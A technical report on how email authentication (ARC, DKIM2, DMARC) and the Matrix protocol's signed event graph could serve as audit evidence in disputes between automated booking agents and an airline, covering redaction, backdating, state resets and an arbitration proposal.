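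The receiver still has to trust the mailing list, because a dishonest intermediary could report that a forged message had passed authentication and sign that report correctly. ARC also records that an intermediary handled the message, but not what it changed. Adams and Levine report that receivers would have needed to rate the reputation of thousands of intermediaries, and that nobody built a working system for this in ten years. Some receivers kept lists of intermediaries they trusted, which worked between known partners but not across the open internet. *DKIM2* (2026), by the email consultancy Word to the Wise, says most receivers report that they can't use or trust ARC signatures.

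ARC has helped investigators in one way. ProPublica noticed that Google adds ARC signatures to many emails that arrive at Gmail. Because the recipient's provider adds the signature, it is evidence that the provider had the message. This is close to a signed receipt, which ordinary email lacks, but the signature is in the recipient's copy and the sender never gets it.

### What DKIM2 adds

DKIM2 is a proposed successor to DKIM, written by engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail. Its signatures cover the sender and recipient on the envelope, and it requires intermediaries to record their changes so that a computer can undo them.

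The first server adds two header fields. Message-Instance contains a hash of the headers and another of the body. DKIM2-Signature contains the envelope addresses, the signing domain, the time and a signature over both fields. DKIM2 covers all headers except those on a fixed list, which includes the Received lines and any header whose name begins with "X-", whereas the old standard lets the signer choose which to cover. DKIM2 also removes the option to sign only the first part of the body.

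Suppose the booking agent accepts the €180 seat by email, and the airline's server forwards the acceptance to a contractor at c.example that handles its fares. The contractor receives a message with two signatures:

| Number | Signing domain | Envelope sender | Envelope recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a.example | agent@a.example | fares@b.example |
| 2 | b.example | fares@b.example | desk@c.example |

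The contractor's server checks that the addresses in the last row exactly match those in the actual delivery. It then checks that each envelope sender belongs to a domain to which the previous signer addressed the message. A spammer who resent the acceptance to someone else would break this chain, unless they controlled b.example and added their own signature. An intermediary that sends copies to several addresses must also add a flag called "exploded". If a large mail provider receives many copies of one message without that flag through an intermediary, it has reason to suspect a replay.

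Changes along the way go into what Clayton and colleagues call a recipe. If a mailing list puts "[fares]" in front of the subject "Fare offer" and adds a footer to a twelve-line message, its server records this:

```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Fare offer"]}]},
 "b": [{"c": [1, 12]}]}
```

The "d" step supplies the old subject, and the "c" step copies lines 1 to 12 of the body and leaves out the footer. The verifier rebuilds the earlier message, hashes it and compares the result with the hashes that the author's server signed, so it no longer has to trust the list. An intermediary that removed a dangerous attachment, for example, may declare that it can't restore the old body. The message then doesn't fully verify, and the receiver has to decide whether to accept it.

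The second row of the table is valuable to an auditor because the airline could not forward the acceptance without signing it, so it can't plausibly deny having received it. If the airline keeps the message without forwarding it, its server adds no signature. The booking company's signature then shows only that it addressed a message to fares@b.example, and it could have signed that message without sending it.

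DKIM2 provides better evidence for failure notices than for successful deliveries. A notice must come from a domain to which the original message was addressed, and that domain signs it. But Clayton and colleagues advise servers to refuse unwanted mail while the connection is still open, which produces only an unsigned error code.

DKIM2 does little to help verify old mail. Keys stay in the same place in the DNS, and domains can still remove them. A message fails if any of its signatures was more than 14 days old on arrival, or dated more than a day in the future, so an auditor who repeats the check years later needs a reliable record of when the message arrived. Signatures could last longer if signers use ML-DSA-44, a method designed to withstand quantum computers, which every verifier must support alongside RSA and another current method. Each ML-DSA-44 signature takes up 3,228 characters.

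### The standards in late 2026

DKIM2 was still a draft after the IETF's meeting in November 2026. The ninth revision of the main document is dated 1 November, and Suped's *IETF publishes first working group draft for DKIM2 DNS records* (2026) dates the current draft on key records to 2 November. CaptainDNS's *DKIM2* notes that the group missed its target of submitting everything for approval by the end of 2025. Software already exists, and the makers of the mail server Stalwart say theirs was the first to support DKIM2, using the July 2026 draft. *IETF to Test DKIM2 Signing on Its Own Mailing Lists* (Touil, 2026) reports that the IETF is preparing to sign mail on its own lists, beginning with the one where engineers discuss DKIM. Mailing lists are a sensible place to start because they broke so many of the old signatures.

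The fate of ARC is less certain. *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Seth, 2026) explains that, in a debate early in the year, the chair of the IETF's DMARC group reported evidence of strong adoption but then became comfortable with retiring ARC before a successor was ready. Adams and Levine's April draft advises operators to stop relying on ARC between organisations. On 24 November, *IETF Puts ARC Retirement on Hold Until DKIM2 Is Finished* (Touil, 2026) reported that the chair now proposed to shelve that draft until DKIM2 is done. Despite the headline, this was not yet a decision.

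Only the DMARC revision is finished. Work on it began in November 2020 (Jones, 2025, *IETF Standards and Email Security*). It was published in May 2026 as three documents, one for the policy and one for each kind of report. The revision moved DMARC from an informational description to the standards track (Van de Meer, 2026, *RFC 9989 löst RFC 7489 ab*), where it is at the lower of two levels (DNSAI, *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk*).

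The revision also changed how receivers decide whether mail.a.example belongs to the same organisation as a.example. They used to consult a public list of domain endings, and now they query the DNS, moving up from the longer name to the shorter. Unlike the list, the DNS keeps no public history of changes, so an auditor who wants to repeat the check later must also save these DNS records when the mail arrives.

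### How many domains take part

DMARCguard's *DKIM2 Draft Tracker* gives DMARC adoption as 30.4% of the 5.5 million domains the vendor scanned for its 2026 survey. A domain can adopt DMARC with a policy of "none", so the share that asks receivers to refuse forgeries is presumably lower. The share of mail under DMARC is probably much higher than 30.4%, because a few large senders send much of it. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use DKIM and publish a DMARC record, though they accept a policy of "none".

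DKIM adoption is harder to measure than DMARC adoption. Researchers can look up a domain's DMARC record at a fixed place in the DNS, but they can find a DKIM key only if they know or guess its selector. They therefore need real messages to measure signing properly, and the providers that handle most of the world's mail hold those messages.

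## Matrix and the shared signed room history, 2014 to 2019

Matrix replaces email's separate mailboxes with one shared history for each conversation. Work on the protocol began in 2014, and version 1.0 came out in June 2019 with most of this design in place. The current specification is version 1.19, which the *v1.19 Changelog* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026.

### Homeservers, users and rooms

A homeserver is a Matrix server that holds its users' accounts. The booking agent might have the address @agent:a.example, and the airline's agent @fares:b.example. The part after the colon is the homeserver's name. The specification's *Appendices* define the part before the colon as opaque to other servers, as in email.

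To reach b.example, another server first looks for a file at a fixed path on b.example's website. The file can point to a different machine, so the airline can hire a company to run its homeserver without changing any addresses. Email uses MX records for the same purpose.

Conversations take place in rooms, and no single server owns a room. Each homeserver with a member in the room receives the room's events from the moment it joins. An event is one signed entry in the history, such as a message, a new member or a change of the room's name. *Server-Server API*, the part of the specification that covers traffic between homeservers, leaves temporary information such as typing notices and read receipts out of the history, so the history won't show that the airline agent read the acceptance. Agents that need a lasting acknowledgement have to send it as an ordinary event.

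Each room follows a numbered set of rules, called its room version, and the room's first event contains the number. *Linearized Matrix* (Ralston and Hodgson, 2023), a proposal for a simpler form of the protocol, explains that a version's rules never change once specified, because servers that applied different rules could end up with different histories. An auditor can therefore recheck an old room under the rules that applied at the time. The examples below use version 12, which Ralston announced in September 2025.

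### The life of one event

Suppose the booking agent accepts the €180 seat. The server at a.example builds this event, in which the values that end in dots are invented and shortened:

```
{
  "type": "com.example.fare.accept",
  "room_id": "!k3Pz…",
  "sender": "@agent:a.example",
  "origin_server_ts": 1796126404000,
  "content": {"offer": "$Vd2k…", "currency": "EUR", "cents": 18000},
  "depth": 11,
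  "prev_events": ["$Vd2k…"],
  "auth_events": ["$pL0w…", "$jA7n…"],
  "hashes": {"sha256": "u5Yc…"},
  "signatures": {"a.example": {"ed25519:nov26": "Zr9e…"}}
}
```

The long number is the sending time in milliseconds since 1970, here four seconds past noon UTC on 1 December 2026. The server supplies this time, and it may be wrong.

The prev_events field lists the newest events that a.example's server had when it made this one, up to 20. Here it lists only the airline's offer. These backward links form the event graph. When two servers send at the same moment, the graph splits into branches, and a later event can join them by listing the last event in each. The depth field gives the event's distance from the start of the room.

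The auth_events field lists the events that allow the agent to speak, which here are the event that sets the room's permission levels and the one that records the agent joining.

The server first converts the event to a canonical form, as DKIM does for mail. Canonical JSON is the shortest version of the data, with the fields in a fixed order. This form allows only whole numbers, which is why the fare is in cents. The server then makes three calculations:

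```
content hash = SHA-256(whole event, without hashes, signatures, unsigned)
skeleton     = event with content hash, minus all that redaction removes
signature    = Ed25519(a.example's private key, skeleton)
event ID     = "$" + SHA-256(skeleton)
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and Ed25519 is a standard signature method. The "unsigned" field, absent from this example, holds data that may change in transit, such as the message's age. The skeleton excludes both the signature and the "unsigned" field.

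The skeleton keeps the sender, the claimed time, the links and the content hash, but drops the text of the message. The signature still protects the text, because changing 18000 to 24000 would produce a different content hash. If somebody later removes the text, the signature and the event ID remain valid, since neither depends on it directly. An auditor can test a program that checks all this on sample events in the *Appendices*, which come with a key and the correct hashes and signatures.

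At launch, the sending server chose each event's ID, a label that ended in the server's own name. *Room Version 3* replaced these labels with hashes because servers sometimes received several events with the same ID and couldn't easily tell which to use. Ralston and Hodgson describe how a dishonest server could send one message to half the room and a different one to the other half under the same ID. Email's Message-ID has the same weakness. With hashed IDs, a Matrix acceptance that names $Vd2k… can refer only to the €180 offer.

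The source file *room_versions.py* in Synapse, a widely used homeserver, lists the later changes to the format. Version 4 changed how the hash is encoded. In the newest format, a room's ID is also a hash, computed from the room's first event, so nobody can start a second room under the same ID.

### Signed requests between servers

The server at a.example pushes the acceptance to every other homeserver in the room. It can put up to 50 events into one HTTPS request, and it signs the request as well as the events. The request signature covers the method, the address, the names of both servers and the whole body. If the request header names the wrong destination, the receiving server must refuse the request, which stops anyone from replaying it to another server.

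If the airline saves this header and the body, it can later prove that a.example addressed these events to b.example. The booking company gets no comparable proof that the airline received them. The airline's server replies with a list of the events and any errors, but only TLS authenticates that reply, so it is as weak a receipt as email's 250 reply.

### Server keys and the notaries that vouch for them

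Each homeserver publishes its public keys at a fixed web address. The list, which the server signs, has three parts that matter to an auditor:

- the keys now in use, which can sign both requests and events;
- old keys, each with the date on which the server stopped using it, which can verify old events but no new requests;
- a date until which other servers may rely on the list.

Servers treat a key as valid for at most seven days into the future, even if the list gives a later expiry date. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key that stayed valid for years, and the owner would have no way to revoke it. Room versions 1 to 4 ignored the expiry date. *Room Version 12* requires a server checking an event to have a key valid at least until the event's claimed time.

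This arrangement suits an auditor better than DKIM, which has no list of old keys. But the rule compares the key's dates with a time the signer supplies, so a thief with a retired key could sign an event and backdate it to when the key was still in use.

A notary is a homeserver that fetches another server's key list and adds its own signature before passing the list on. If b.example goes offline, notaries should keep returning the last list they received so that others can still check old events. A server can query several notaries and compare the lists they return, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false key by tampering with DNS. The designers borrowed this idea from the Perspectives Project. An auditor could save a list signed by b.example and two unrelated notaries, which would make it hard for the airline to deny that the key was its own.

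Notaries protect an auditor only if they are independent of each other and of the companies in the dispute. Many servers may rely on their software's default notary. Continuwuity, a homeserver program, used to trust matrix.org, the server of the foundation that looks after the protocol. Andy P (2026), in *This Week in Matrix 2026-12-04*, reports that it now trusts two servers of its own project, and that any Continuwuity server can act as a notary. The same bulletin lists a new proposal for server keys that would also withstand quantum computers, but Matrix currently supports only Ed25519.

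An early version of the *Federation API* had homeservers publish fingerprints of their TLS certificates alongside their signing keys. The current specification requires a certificate from a recognised authority, as websites use. Both methods tie a server to a domain rather than a company. *Server-Server API* warns that whoever takes over a domain can pose as its previous owner and request past messages from other servers. If the booking company went bankrupt and let a.example lapse, the next owner could request the messages about the rebooking.

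### Which events a server accepts

When the acceptance arrives, the server at b.example checks it in this order:

1. If the event has the wrong format, or lacks a valid signature from the sender's homeserver, the server drops it.
2. If the text doesn't match the content hash, the server keeps only the skeleton.
3. If the events in auth_events don't allow the sender to do this, or the state of the room just before the event doesn't, the server rejects the event.
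4. If the event passes those tests but the room's current state forbids it, the server "soft fails" it. It stores the event but doesn't show it to users or link new events to it.

The second check assumes that somebody has already redacted the event. A server relaying the acceptance to an outsider could therefore alter the price, and the outsider would see an acceptance without any text. To tell tampering from a real redaction, the outsider has to look for a redaction event in the history or ask another server for the full version.

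The permission rules mostly concern membership and rank. A sender must have joined the room and have the power level required for that kind of event. By default, members need level 50 to remove or ban others or to redact their messages. In room version 12, the room's creator has an unlimited level that nobody can take away. The rules don't check whether an agent is acting within the passenger's mandate. If a booking agent has permission to post in the room, the servers will pass on its acceptance of a fare whether the fare is €180 or €18,000.

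Soft failure exists because a banned member's server can attach a new event to a point in the graph before the ban, and other servers can't distinguish it from a genuine event that arrived late. Dougal (2026), in *Project Hydra (phase 2+3)*, calls doing this deliberately "backdating". The protocol's designers are still working on defences.

Since March 2026, a room can also have a policy server, mainly to keep out spam. Every homeserver must request the policy server's signature on each event before sending the event to the others, and events without that signature soft fail. A dispute service could run such a server and would then handle each message before the other company received it. But the signature has no timestamp of its own, and the server's operator could block messages by refusing to sign them.

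### When servers disagree about the room

A room's state is the set of facts its events have established, such as its members, their power levels and the room's name. Ordinary messages don't change it. If the graph splits and each branch gives the room a different name, all servers must settle on the same name when the branches join, which they do by calculation rather than by vote.

Each server collects the entries on which the branches differ, along with the events that authorise them. It first applies the events that could remove somebody's permissions, such as bans and power level changes. It places authorising events before those that depend on them, and otherwise puts events from senders with more power first. Then it applies the remaining events, skipping any that the rules no longer allow. If two changes to the room's name rest on the same permissions, the server applies them in order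 of claimed time, so the later one wins, and uses the event IDs to break ties.

Sending offers and acceptances as ordinary messages is therefore safer than making "offer open" or "offer accepted" part of the room's state. If an acceptance and a withdrawal crossed in the room's state, the company that claimed the later time could win. As ordinary messages, both stay in the graph, and the companies can agree in advance what happens when they cross.

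The first version of this calculation sometimes undid settled changes, such as a change of permissions. The proposal for its replacement, *1442 state resolution*, was meant to make these "state resets" rarer. They still happened, and Ralston lists fewer resets as a benefit of room version 12.

### How an offline server catches up

Suppose b.example's server is down for twenty minutes. The server at a.example must retry its last request until it succeeds before sending the next one. Once b.example is back, it may receive an event that links to another it has never seen. It then requests the missing events from another server in the room, listing the events it already has. That server follows the links backwards and returns what it finds, by default up to ten events at a time. A server that has just joined can fetch older history in a similar way.

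Any server in the room can supply the missing events, because each event carries the signature of the server that created it. With email, only a.example or a relay that still holds the message can resend it. If a fire destroyed the booking company's machines, a third server could still supply the acceptance, and the airline could check that it was genuine.

The links also reveal missing events. If the airline hands an auditor a history without the €180 offer, the acceptance still contains the offer's hash, so the auditor can ask what $Vd2k… was. A deleted email leaves no such trace. The links don't protect the newest event on a branch, because nothing links to it yet. If a.example sent the acceptance only to b.example, and b.example never linked to it, the airline could delete it without leaving a gap in its own copy.

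### The rebooking with a third server in the room

Imagine that a dispute service runs a homeserver at witness.example. It creates the room, sets the permissions and invites both agents. This produces eight set-up events, including one for each member's joining. Four messages follow on 1 December:

| Event ID | Sender | Content | Links back to | Claimed time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q7Lm… | @agent:a.example | Asks for a seat on the evening flight | Last set-up event | 11:59:50 |
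| $Vd2k… | @fares:b.example | Offers a seat for €180 | $q7Lm… | 11:59:58 |
| $Hc4w… | @fares:b.example | Withdraws the offer and quotes €240 | $Vd2k… | 12:00:03 |
| $8sTn… | @agent:a.example | Accepts $Vd2k… | $Vd2k… | 12:00:04 |

The graph therefore splits after the offer:

```
$q7Lm… <--- $Vd2k… <--- $8sTn…  (acceptance)
                   <--- $Hc4w…  (withdrawal, €240)
```

The dispute service can give a court all four events and the key lists that notaries have signed. The court can confirm that b.example signed an offer of €180 and that a.example accepted exactly that offer. It can also see that neither the withdrawal nor the acceptance links to the other, so the messages crossed, or at least each server signed its message without acknowledging the other's. Whether the passenger gets the seat depends on the contract, which might provide that an acceptance stands unless it links to a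 withdrawal.

That rule gives the airline a reason to cheat. Its server could receive the acceptance, wait a minute, and then create a withdrawal that links only to the offer and bears an earlier time. The graph would look the same as if the airline had created the withdrawal before receiving the acceptance. But witness.example's log would show that the acceptance arrived at about 12:00:04 and the withdrawal a minute later. Relying on the log means trusting the dispute service, though the service has no stake in the fare.

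The service can make that word harder to change by sending an event of its own whenever a message arrives. Suppose it sends $Wt1… two seconds after the acceptance, with a link to $8sTn…. If the airline's next event links to $Wt1…, then b.example has signed a history that includes the acceptance, and it can hardly claim later that no acceptance existed. Ordinary replies have the same effect, because every event is a signed acknowledgement of the events it links to and of everything earlier on those branches. Such an acknowledgement is close to the receipt that email lacks, but the airline can still withhold it by staying silent or by linking to older events.

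Under version 12, a room's creator has unlimited power in it. If the airline had created the room, it could have redacted the booking agent's acceptance or banned the agent before the agent replied.

### Redaction and the duty to erase

Redaction removes an event's text from the shared history. A member sends a redaction event that identifies the target, and each server must then strip the target down to its essential fields. For most types of event, this deletes all the content. A few types keep parts that other events depend on, and since *Room Version 11* a room's first event keeps all its content. The stripped event keeps its signature, ID and links, so later events still verify.

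A redaction takes effect if the member who sends it has a high enough power level or belongs to the same homeserver as the original sender. The airline can therefore always redact its own €180 offer, even after a dispute has begun. The history would still show that b.example signed a fare offer at a stated time, and that someone at b.example later asked for its removal. If the booking company or the dispute service had saved the full event elsewhere, the auditor could hash it and compare the result with the content hash in the skeleton, and a match would prove that the airline had offered €180.

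The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include data a company needs for legal claims. Redaction helps a company comply but isn't enough by itself. The skeleton of a redacted message keeps the sender's address and the time, so an address such as @agent-for-jane-smith:a.example would remain for as long as the room does. Companies should therefore give their agents addresses that don't identify the customer. The booking company also can't check that the airline has deleted its copy.

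The content hash can also reveal what redaction removed. After an offer is redacted, only its content is unknown, and the format is probably the same as in other offers. An ordinary computer could try every fare from €1 to €1,000 in one-cent steps, about 100,000 possibilities, and find the one that produces the right hash in less than a second. Ralston and Hodgson consider it generally impractical to recover messages from event IDs. That is reasonable for free text, but not for a price, or for a passenger's name when the guesser has a list of passengers. Agents can prevent such guesses by adding a long random value to the content of each message. Once every unredacted copy is gone, nobody can then recover the price, which protects the passenger's privacy but also keeps the price from later auditors.

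Some servers also delete old events without a redaction. Andy P (2026), in *This Week in Matrix 2026-11-27*, reports that the homeserver program Zendrite now supports retention periods for rooms. Zendrite stops serving events older than the limit to other servers and removes them from its database. If every server in the rebooking room ran Zendrite with a 30-day limit, the shared history would be deleted before many card disputes began, so the dispute service would need an archive outside the room.

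### Copies, order and identity compared with email

| | Email with DKIM | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One in each company's mailbox, if both keep their mail | One on every homeserver in the room, until its operator or a retention rule deletes it |
| Order | Claimed sending times, and replies that refer to a label | Links by hash, which put a reply after its original but leave crossed messages unordered |
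| Sender identity | An optional domain signature, which DMARC can compare with the visible address | A compulsory signature by the homeserver named in the sender's address |

A Matrix server discards any event that the sender's own homeserver hasn't signed, so Matrix needs no equivalent of DMARC. In room versions 1 and 2, some events also needed a signature from the server named in the event ID. *Room Version 3* dropped that requirement when event IDs became hashes.

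Matrix is no better than email at identifying which user at a domain sent a message, because the homeserver holds the signing key. In encrypted rooms, users' own devices also hold keys, but the servers cannot read the text.

### Linearized Matrix: one list in place of the graph

Matrix is difficult to implement because every server has to handle branches in the event graph and resolve conflicts. Ralston and Hodgson, both at the Matrix.org Foundation, proposed a simpler design to an IETF group that was working on messaging between competing chat services. In their draft of July 2023, one server per room, the hub, sets the order of events. The draft was due to expire in January 2024.

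The other servers, called participants, send events only to the hub. When the booking agent accepts the fare, a.example signs a partial event and sends it to the hub. The hub checks it against the room's rules and adds its own name and a link to the single preceding event, so the room's history forms a single list. It then distributes the completed event to everyone. The participant's signature and hashes stay in the event, so the hub can't change €180 to €240 without detection.

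In the rebooking, the acceptance and the withdrawal would reach the hub separately, and the hub would put them in order. Both companies could agree in their contract to accept that order. Participants would also need much less software, because they would never have to merge branches.

However, everyone relies on the hub to deliver events and put them in order. If b.example were the hub, the airline could place its withdrawal ahead of an acceptance that had arrived first, or never pass the acceptance on. Participants may leave storage to the hub, so there may also be fewer copies to compare. Because the hub adds the links, a.example no longer signs a statement of which events it had when it accepted, and neither does any other participant except the hub.

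The hub could keep two lists and show each company a different one. The lists' event IDs would differ, but the companies would notice only if they compared IDs without going through the hub. In ordinary Matrix, servers send events directly to each other, which makes this deception harder to keep up.

Ralston and Hodgson limit this dependence in two ways. A room can move its hub to another server, and a company that doesn't trust the hub can take part as a full Matrix server and use the graph. They left open whether a room should have several hubs to choose from, and whether each server should have to store the events it creates. The storage requirement seems worth having for two companies that are likely to end up in a dispute, since without it the only copy of the acceptance might be on the airline's server.

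## Disputed order and membership in Matrix rooms, 2020 to 2026

Ordinary Matrix has no hub, so no server sets the order of events for the others. The servers can still agree on which events a room's history contains. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have determined the limits of that agreement, and Matrix's developers are still working on the cases it doesn't cover.

### What honest servers are bound to agree on

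In *Analysis of the Matrix Event Graph Replicated Data Type*, Jacob, Beer and colleagues (2020) proved that honest servers (those that follow the protocol) holding the same events have the same graph, whatever order the events arrived in. They call the event graph a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure that several computers can change separately and merge later without negotiating.

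The proof relies on servers being able to change the graph only by adding events, each with its links to earlier ones. If one of those earlier events hasn't arrived yet, the server waits for it before adding the new one. Adding two events in either order produces the same graph, just as with adding items to a set. Since events never leave the graph, an event that is ready to be added stays ready.

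The result holds however many of the other servers are dishonest. Systems that settle disagreements by vote are more fragile because they need at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones, as Dougal (2025) notes in *Improving the security of the federation protocol*. A vote would need four servers to tolerate one dishonest server, and the rebooking room has three.

Equivocation doesn't break the agreement either. Suppose the airline's server signs an offer of €180 for a.example and one of €240 for witness.example, both linked to the same request. The two events have different hashes, so the servers can tell them apart. When the booking company and the dispute service next send events that link to the offers, each server detects that it lacks one and fetches it, so both then hold both signed offers. *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2025) gives a medical example,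 in which an insurer tells a patient that it will pay for a treatment and tells the doctor that it won't. The patient and the doctor eventually both have proof of the contradiction.

An earlier paper, *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2023), makes the argument for a whole family of such structures and finds that convergence requires only the hashes. Signatures become necessary when one server has to prove to another that a third wrote an event, and an auditor needs the same proof.

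These proofs assume that nobody can find two events with the same hash and that dishonest servers can't permanently cut honest ones off from each other. The 2020 proof also assumes a fixed, known set of servers and leaves out the rules about who may do what. The proofs also require any event that reaches one honest server to eventually reach them all, and Jacob and colleagues found that Matrix only partly met this condition. A server that misses an event finds out only when a later one links to it, so agreement depends on the conversation continuing. If a.example's server crashed after delivering the acceptance only to witness.example, and nobody wrote in the room again, the airline might never receive it. Jacob and colleagues proposed that servers periodically announce the newest events they hold, so that others can request what they lack.

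### Permissions without a final order

*Matrix Decomposition* (Jacob, Becker and colleagues, 2020), a companion analysis of Matrix's access control, explains that Matrix, unlike many record-keeping systems, has no finality, a point after which the history is settled. A server that has been cut off for a month may return with a month of genuine events, and the other servers must accept them. They can therefore never close an old part of the graph to new events.

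The analysis concludes that sound access control still seems possible under three assumptions: the rules contain no loopholes, every honest server applies them identically, and when two users conflict, the one with the higher power level is the honest one. The last assumption suits a chat room with a trusted moderator, but not a dispute between two companies, where power levels may only reflect who set up the room.

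Servers didn't always apply the rules identically. The specification limited whole numbers to about nine quadrillion either side of zero, but the Synapse server software accepted larger ones. An attacker with enough rank could have permanently split a room by setting a power level outside that range, because Synapse servers would have accepted the event and stricter servers would have rejected it. Synapse also rejected events with more than 20 links to earlier ones, although the specification had no such limit at the time. An attacker could have created enough branches to make Synapse reject other servers' honest events. The specification has since adopted the limit. The researchers reported these flaws privately and called for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the rules have the intended properties. An auditor who recalculates a room's membership should compare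 results from more than one program.

Even with perfect software, a server's answer about who was in a room at a given time can change. Jacob and Hartenstein distinguish two orders of the same events. In the stored graph, the events that precede a given event never change. To work out membership, however, a server has to arrange all the events in a single sequence, and an event that arrives late can be inserted anywhere its links allow. An auditor who asks whether the booking agent had permission to post at noon might get "yes" this month and "no" the next, because the server has since received an old removal event. The audit report should therefore list the newest events used in the calculation, so that somebody else can repeat it.

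### A backdated acceptance

Suppose the booking agent never answered the €180 offer and the airline never withdrew it. At 12:30 the dispute service bans the agent because the booking company's contract has ended. By 12:40 the fare has risen to €400, and the company wishes it had accepted. Its server creates an acceptance that claims to date from 12:20 and links it to the offer, ignoring the ban:

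```
$Vd2k… <--- ban of @agent:a.example   (sent 12:30)
 offer <--- acceptance of €180        (created 12:40, claims 12:20)
```

The server at b.example already has the ban when this event arrives. The event is correctly formatted and its signature verifies. It cites the agent's joining and the room's permission levels, which allowed the agent to post, and the agent was still a member at the chosen point in the graph. The event fails only the check against the room's current state, so the airline's server soft-fails it and the airline agent never sees it.

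The signature is valid because a ban removes permission to post in a room but does not change the server's key. An auditor who examined only signatures and links would conclude that a genuine offer was genuinely accepted before the ban.

A soft failure also does not prove that anyone cheated. If the booking company had really accepted at 12:20 and then lost its connection for twenty minutes, the graph would look the same, and the servers would hide an honest acceptance. The outcome also depends on what each server has received. If b.example had been offline since 12:25 and received the acceptance before the ban, its agent would have seen it and might have booked the seat.

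Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, calls backdating detectable when a participant's new event sits on a separate branch from that participant's own earlier event. If the booking agent had declined the offer at 12:15, an acceptance linked directly to the offer would be on a separate branch from the refusal, although a.example must have known about its own refusal. To avoid this, the company would have to link the acceptance to the refusal, which would show that it came later. But Dougal warns against expelling every participant who creates such a branch, because a server restored from a backup can lose its latest events and fork from them by accident.

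The rebooking companies can make backdating harder to hide by acknowledging each other's events often. Once a.example has signed an event that links to the airline's withdrawal, it can't place an acceptance before that withdrawal without forking from its own history. Frequent acknowledgement doesn't help with a ban, because a banned agent never gets to acknowledge the ban.

### Project Hydra and room version 12

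Matrix rooms also suffered from state resets. Unlike backdating, which abuses rules that work as designed, a state reset changed a room's membership or permissions without a valid event. People reappeared in rooms they had left, servers stopped recognising members who were present, and permissions reverted. The affected rooms included one for the Rust programming language and the Matrix.org Foundation's office room.

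Dougal explains that this happened because servers fetched a snapshot of a room's state on each branch, plus the events that authorised it, rather than every change to the state. They couldn't fully verify the snapshot. When two branches joined, the calculation of the room's state could lack a step leading to a recent change, and so fall back to an older value.

Work on a fix began in 2022, stopped for lack of money and resumed at the end of 2024 under the name Project Hydra. The developers worked in secret with the makers of other homeserver software, released the fixes on 11 August 2025 and published the details three days later. They disclosed two vulnerabilities, both listed in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. CVE-2025-49090 allowed a malicious server to trigger state resets with a crafted series of events. CVE-2025-54315 was the lack of a cryptographic guarantee that a room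 had only one first event. In theory, an attacker might have introduced a false first event and taken over the room, but this failed when the developers tried it on real servers.

Room version 12 made three changes:

- The calculation that merges branches now starts from an empty state and replays more events, including those that lie between any two disputed ones.
- A room's ID is the hash of its first event, which rules out a false one.
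- A room's creators openly have unlimited power.

The last change made official a power that creators already had. Even a creator who had left the room or given up their rank could overrule every later administrator by attaching an event near the start of the graph, before anybody else had any rank. Version 12 also allows a room to have several creators, who can't demote each other. The airline and the booking company could therefore create their room jointly, so that neither could shut the other out.

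Existing rooms keep their old rules until an administrator upgrades them. The developers rated the flaws "high" rather than "critical", because an attacker could corrupt a room's state but not read its messages, and they knew of no attacks. They say the new version fixes the most common resets but not all of them.

Closed federations whose members trust each other were not affected. The developers cited BwMessenger in the German armed forces, Tchap in the French government, and TI-Messenger in German healthcare. Admitting only approved servers would not be enough to protect AI providers in the same way, because the protection depends on every operator being trustworthy and approval only establishes who the operators are. The airline could pass any admission check and still have a reason to tamper with the room a year later.

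### Appointing an arbiter

Dougal's paper addresses the problem that Hydra's first phase left open. Suppose the airline and the booking company each have an administrator of equal rank in the room, and each removes the other. They may have acted at the same moment, or the airline may have acted first and the booking company retaliated with a backdated removal. Both histories produce the same graph, so no rule based only on the graph can favour the right side in both cases.

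The paper describes how several such rules can be abused. If the more senior administrator always wins, that administrator can also defeat a justified removal by retaliating. If the rule compares times or hashes, a cheat can claim a convenient time or make small changes to an event until its hash wins. If administrators vote, one of them can backdate the appointment of fake administrators to gain votes.

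The proposed solution, Epoch-Resolved Arbitration (ERA), relies on information from outside the dispute. Each room has a designated finality arbiter, a participant that periodically publishes an "epoch event" listing the newest events in its own copy of the graph. Those events, and all their ancestors not covered by an earlier epoch, form one epoch. Servers sort events by epoch before they apply any other rule. Events not yet covered by an epoch come last, regardless of which events they link to.

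In the ban example, let witness.example be the arbiter and publish an epoch event at 12:31:

```
epoch 1:  request, offer, ban
pending:  acceptance (links to the offer)
```

The acceptance now comes after the ban, so the booking agent had no permission to send it. The company can't change this by claiming a different time or choosing a different link. An honest acceptance that arrived late would also fail, because the order depends on when the arbiter received it.

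ERA doesn't automatically settle the original rebooking, in which the acceptance and the withdrawal crossed within a second. Both would probably fall into one epoch, where the servers fall back on criteria such as claimed times and hashes. To settle the order, the arbiter would have to publish an epoch event after each offer, withdrawal or acceptance it receives. The paper allows epochs on demand, although they are meant for removals and demotions.

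Everyone in the room has to trust the arbiter to publish a single sequence of epochs without deliberately delaying events. A dishonest arbiter could publish two conflicting epochs to reorder the history. But it would have to sign both, so anyone holding the two could prove the misconduct. The room could then switch to the next arbiter on a list agreed in advance, though the new arbiter might sort some events into different epochs. A deliberate delay is harder to prove because it looks like a slow network. Encrypting the messages would make it harder for the arbiter to favour one side, because it couldn't tell an offer from a withdrawal.

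If the arbiter goes offline, participants can still send messages, and nobody can reorder the epochs already published. But the pending part of the history grows, and participants can still backdate messages within it. The airline could therefore reserve a seat as soon as an acceptance arrives and issue the ticket only once an epoch covers that acceptance. A long outage would then delay tickets but not negotiations.

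The paper suggests that in Matrix the room's creator could be the arbiter, since everyone already depends on the creator. Spreading the job over several organisations would do little for most existing rooms. In March 2026 Dougal examined 213,490 rooms on matrix.org with at least three privileged users and found that administrators mostly shared one domain. A booking company, an airline and a dispute service would have three domains, but if either company created the room and acted as arbiter, it would rule on the order of its own messages.

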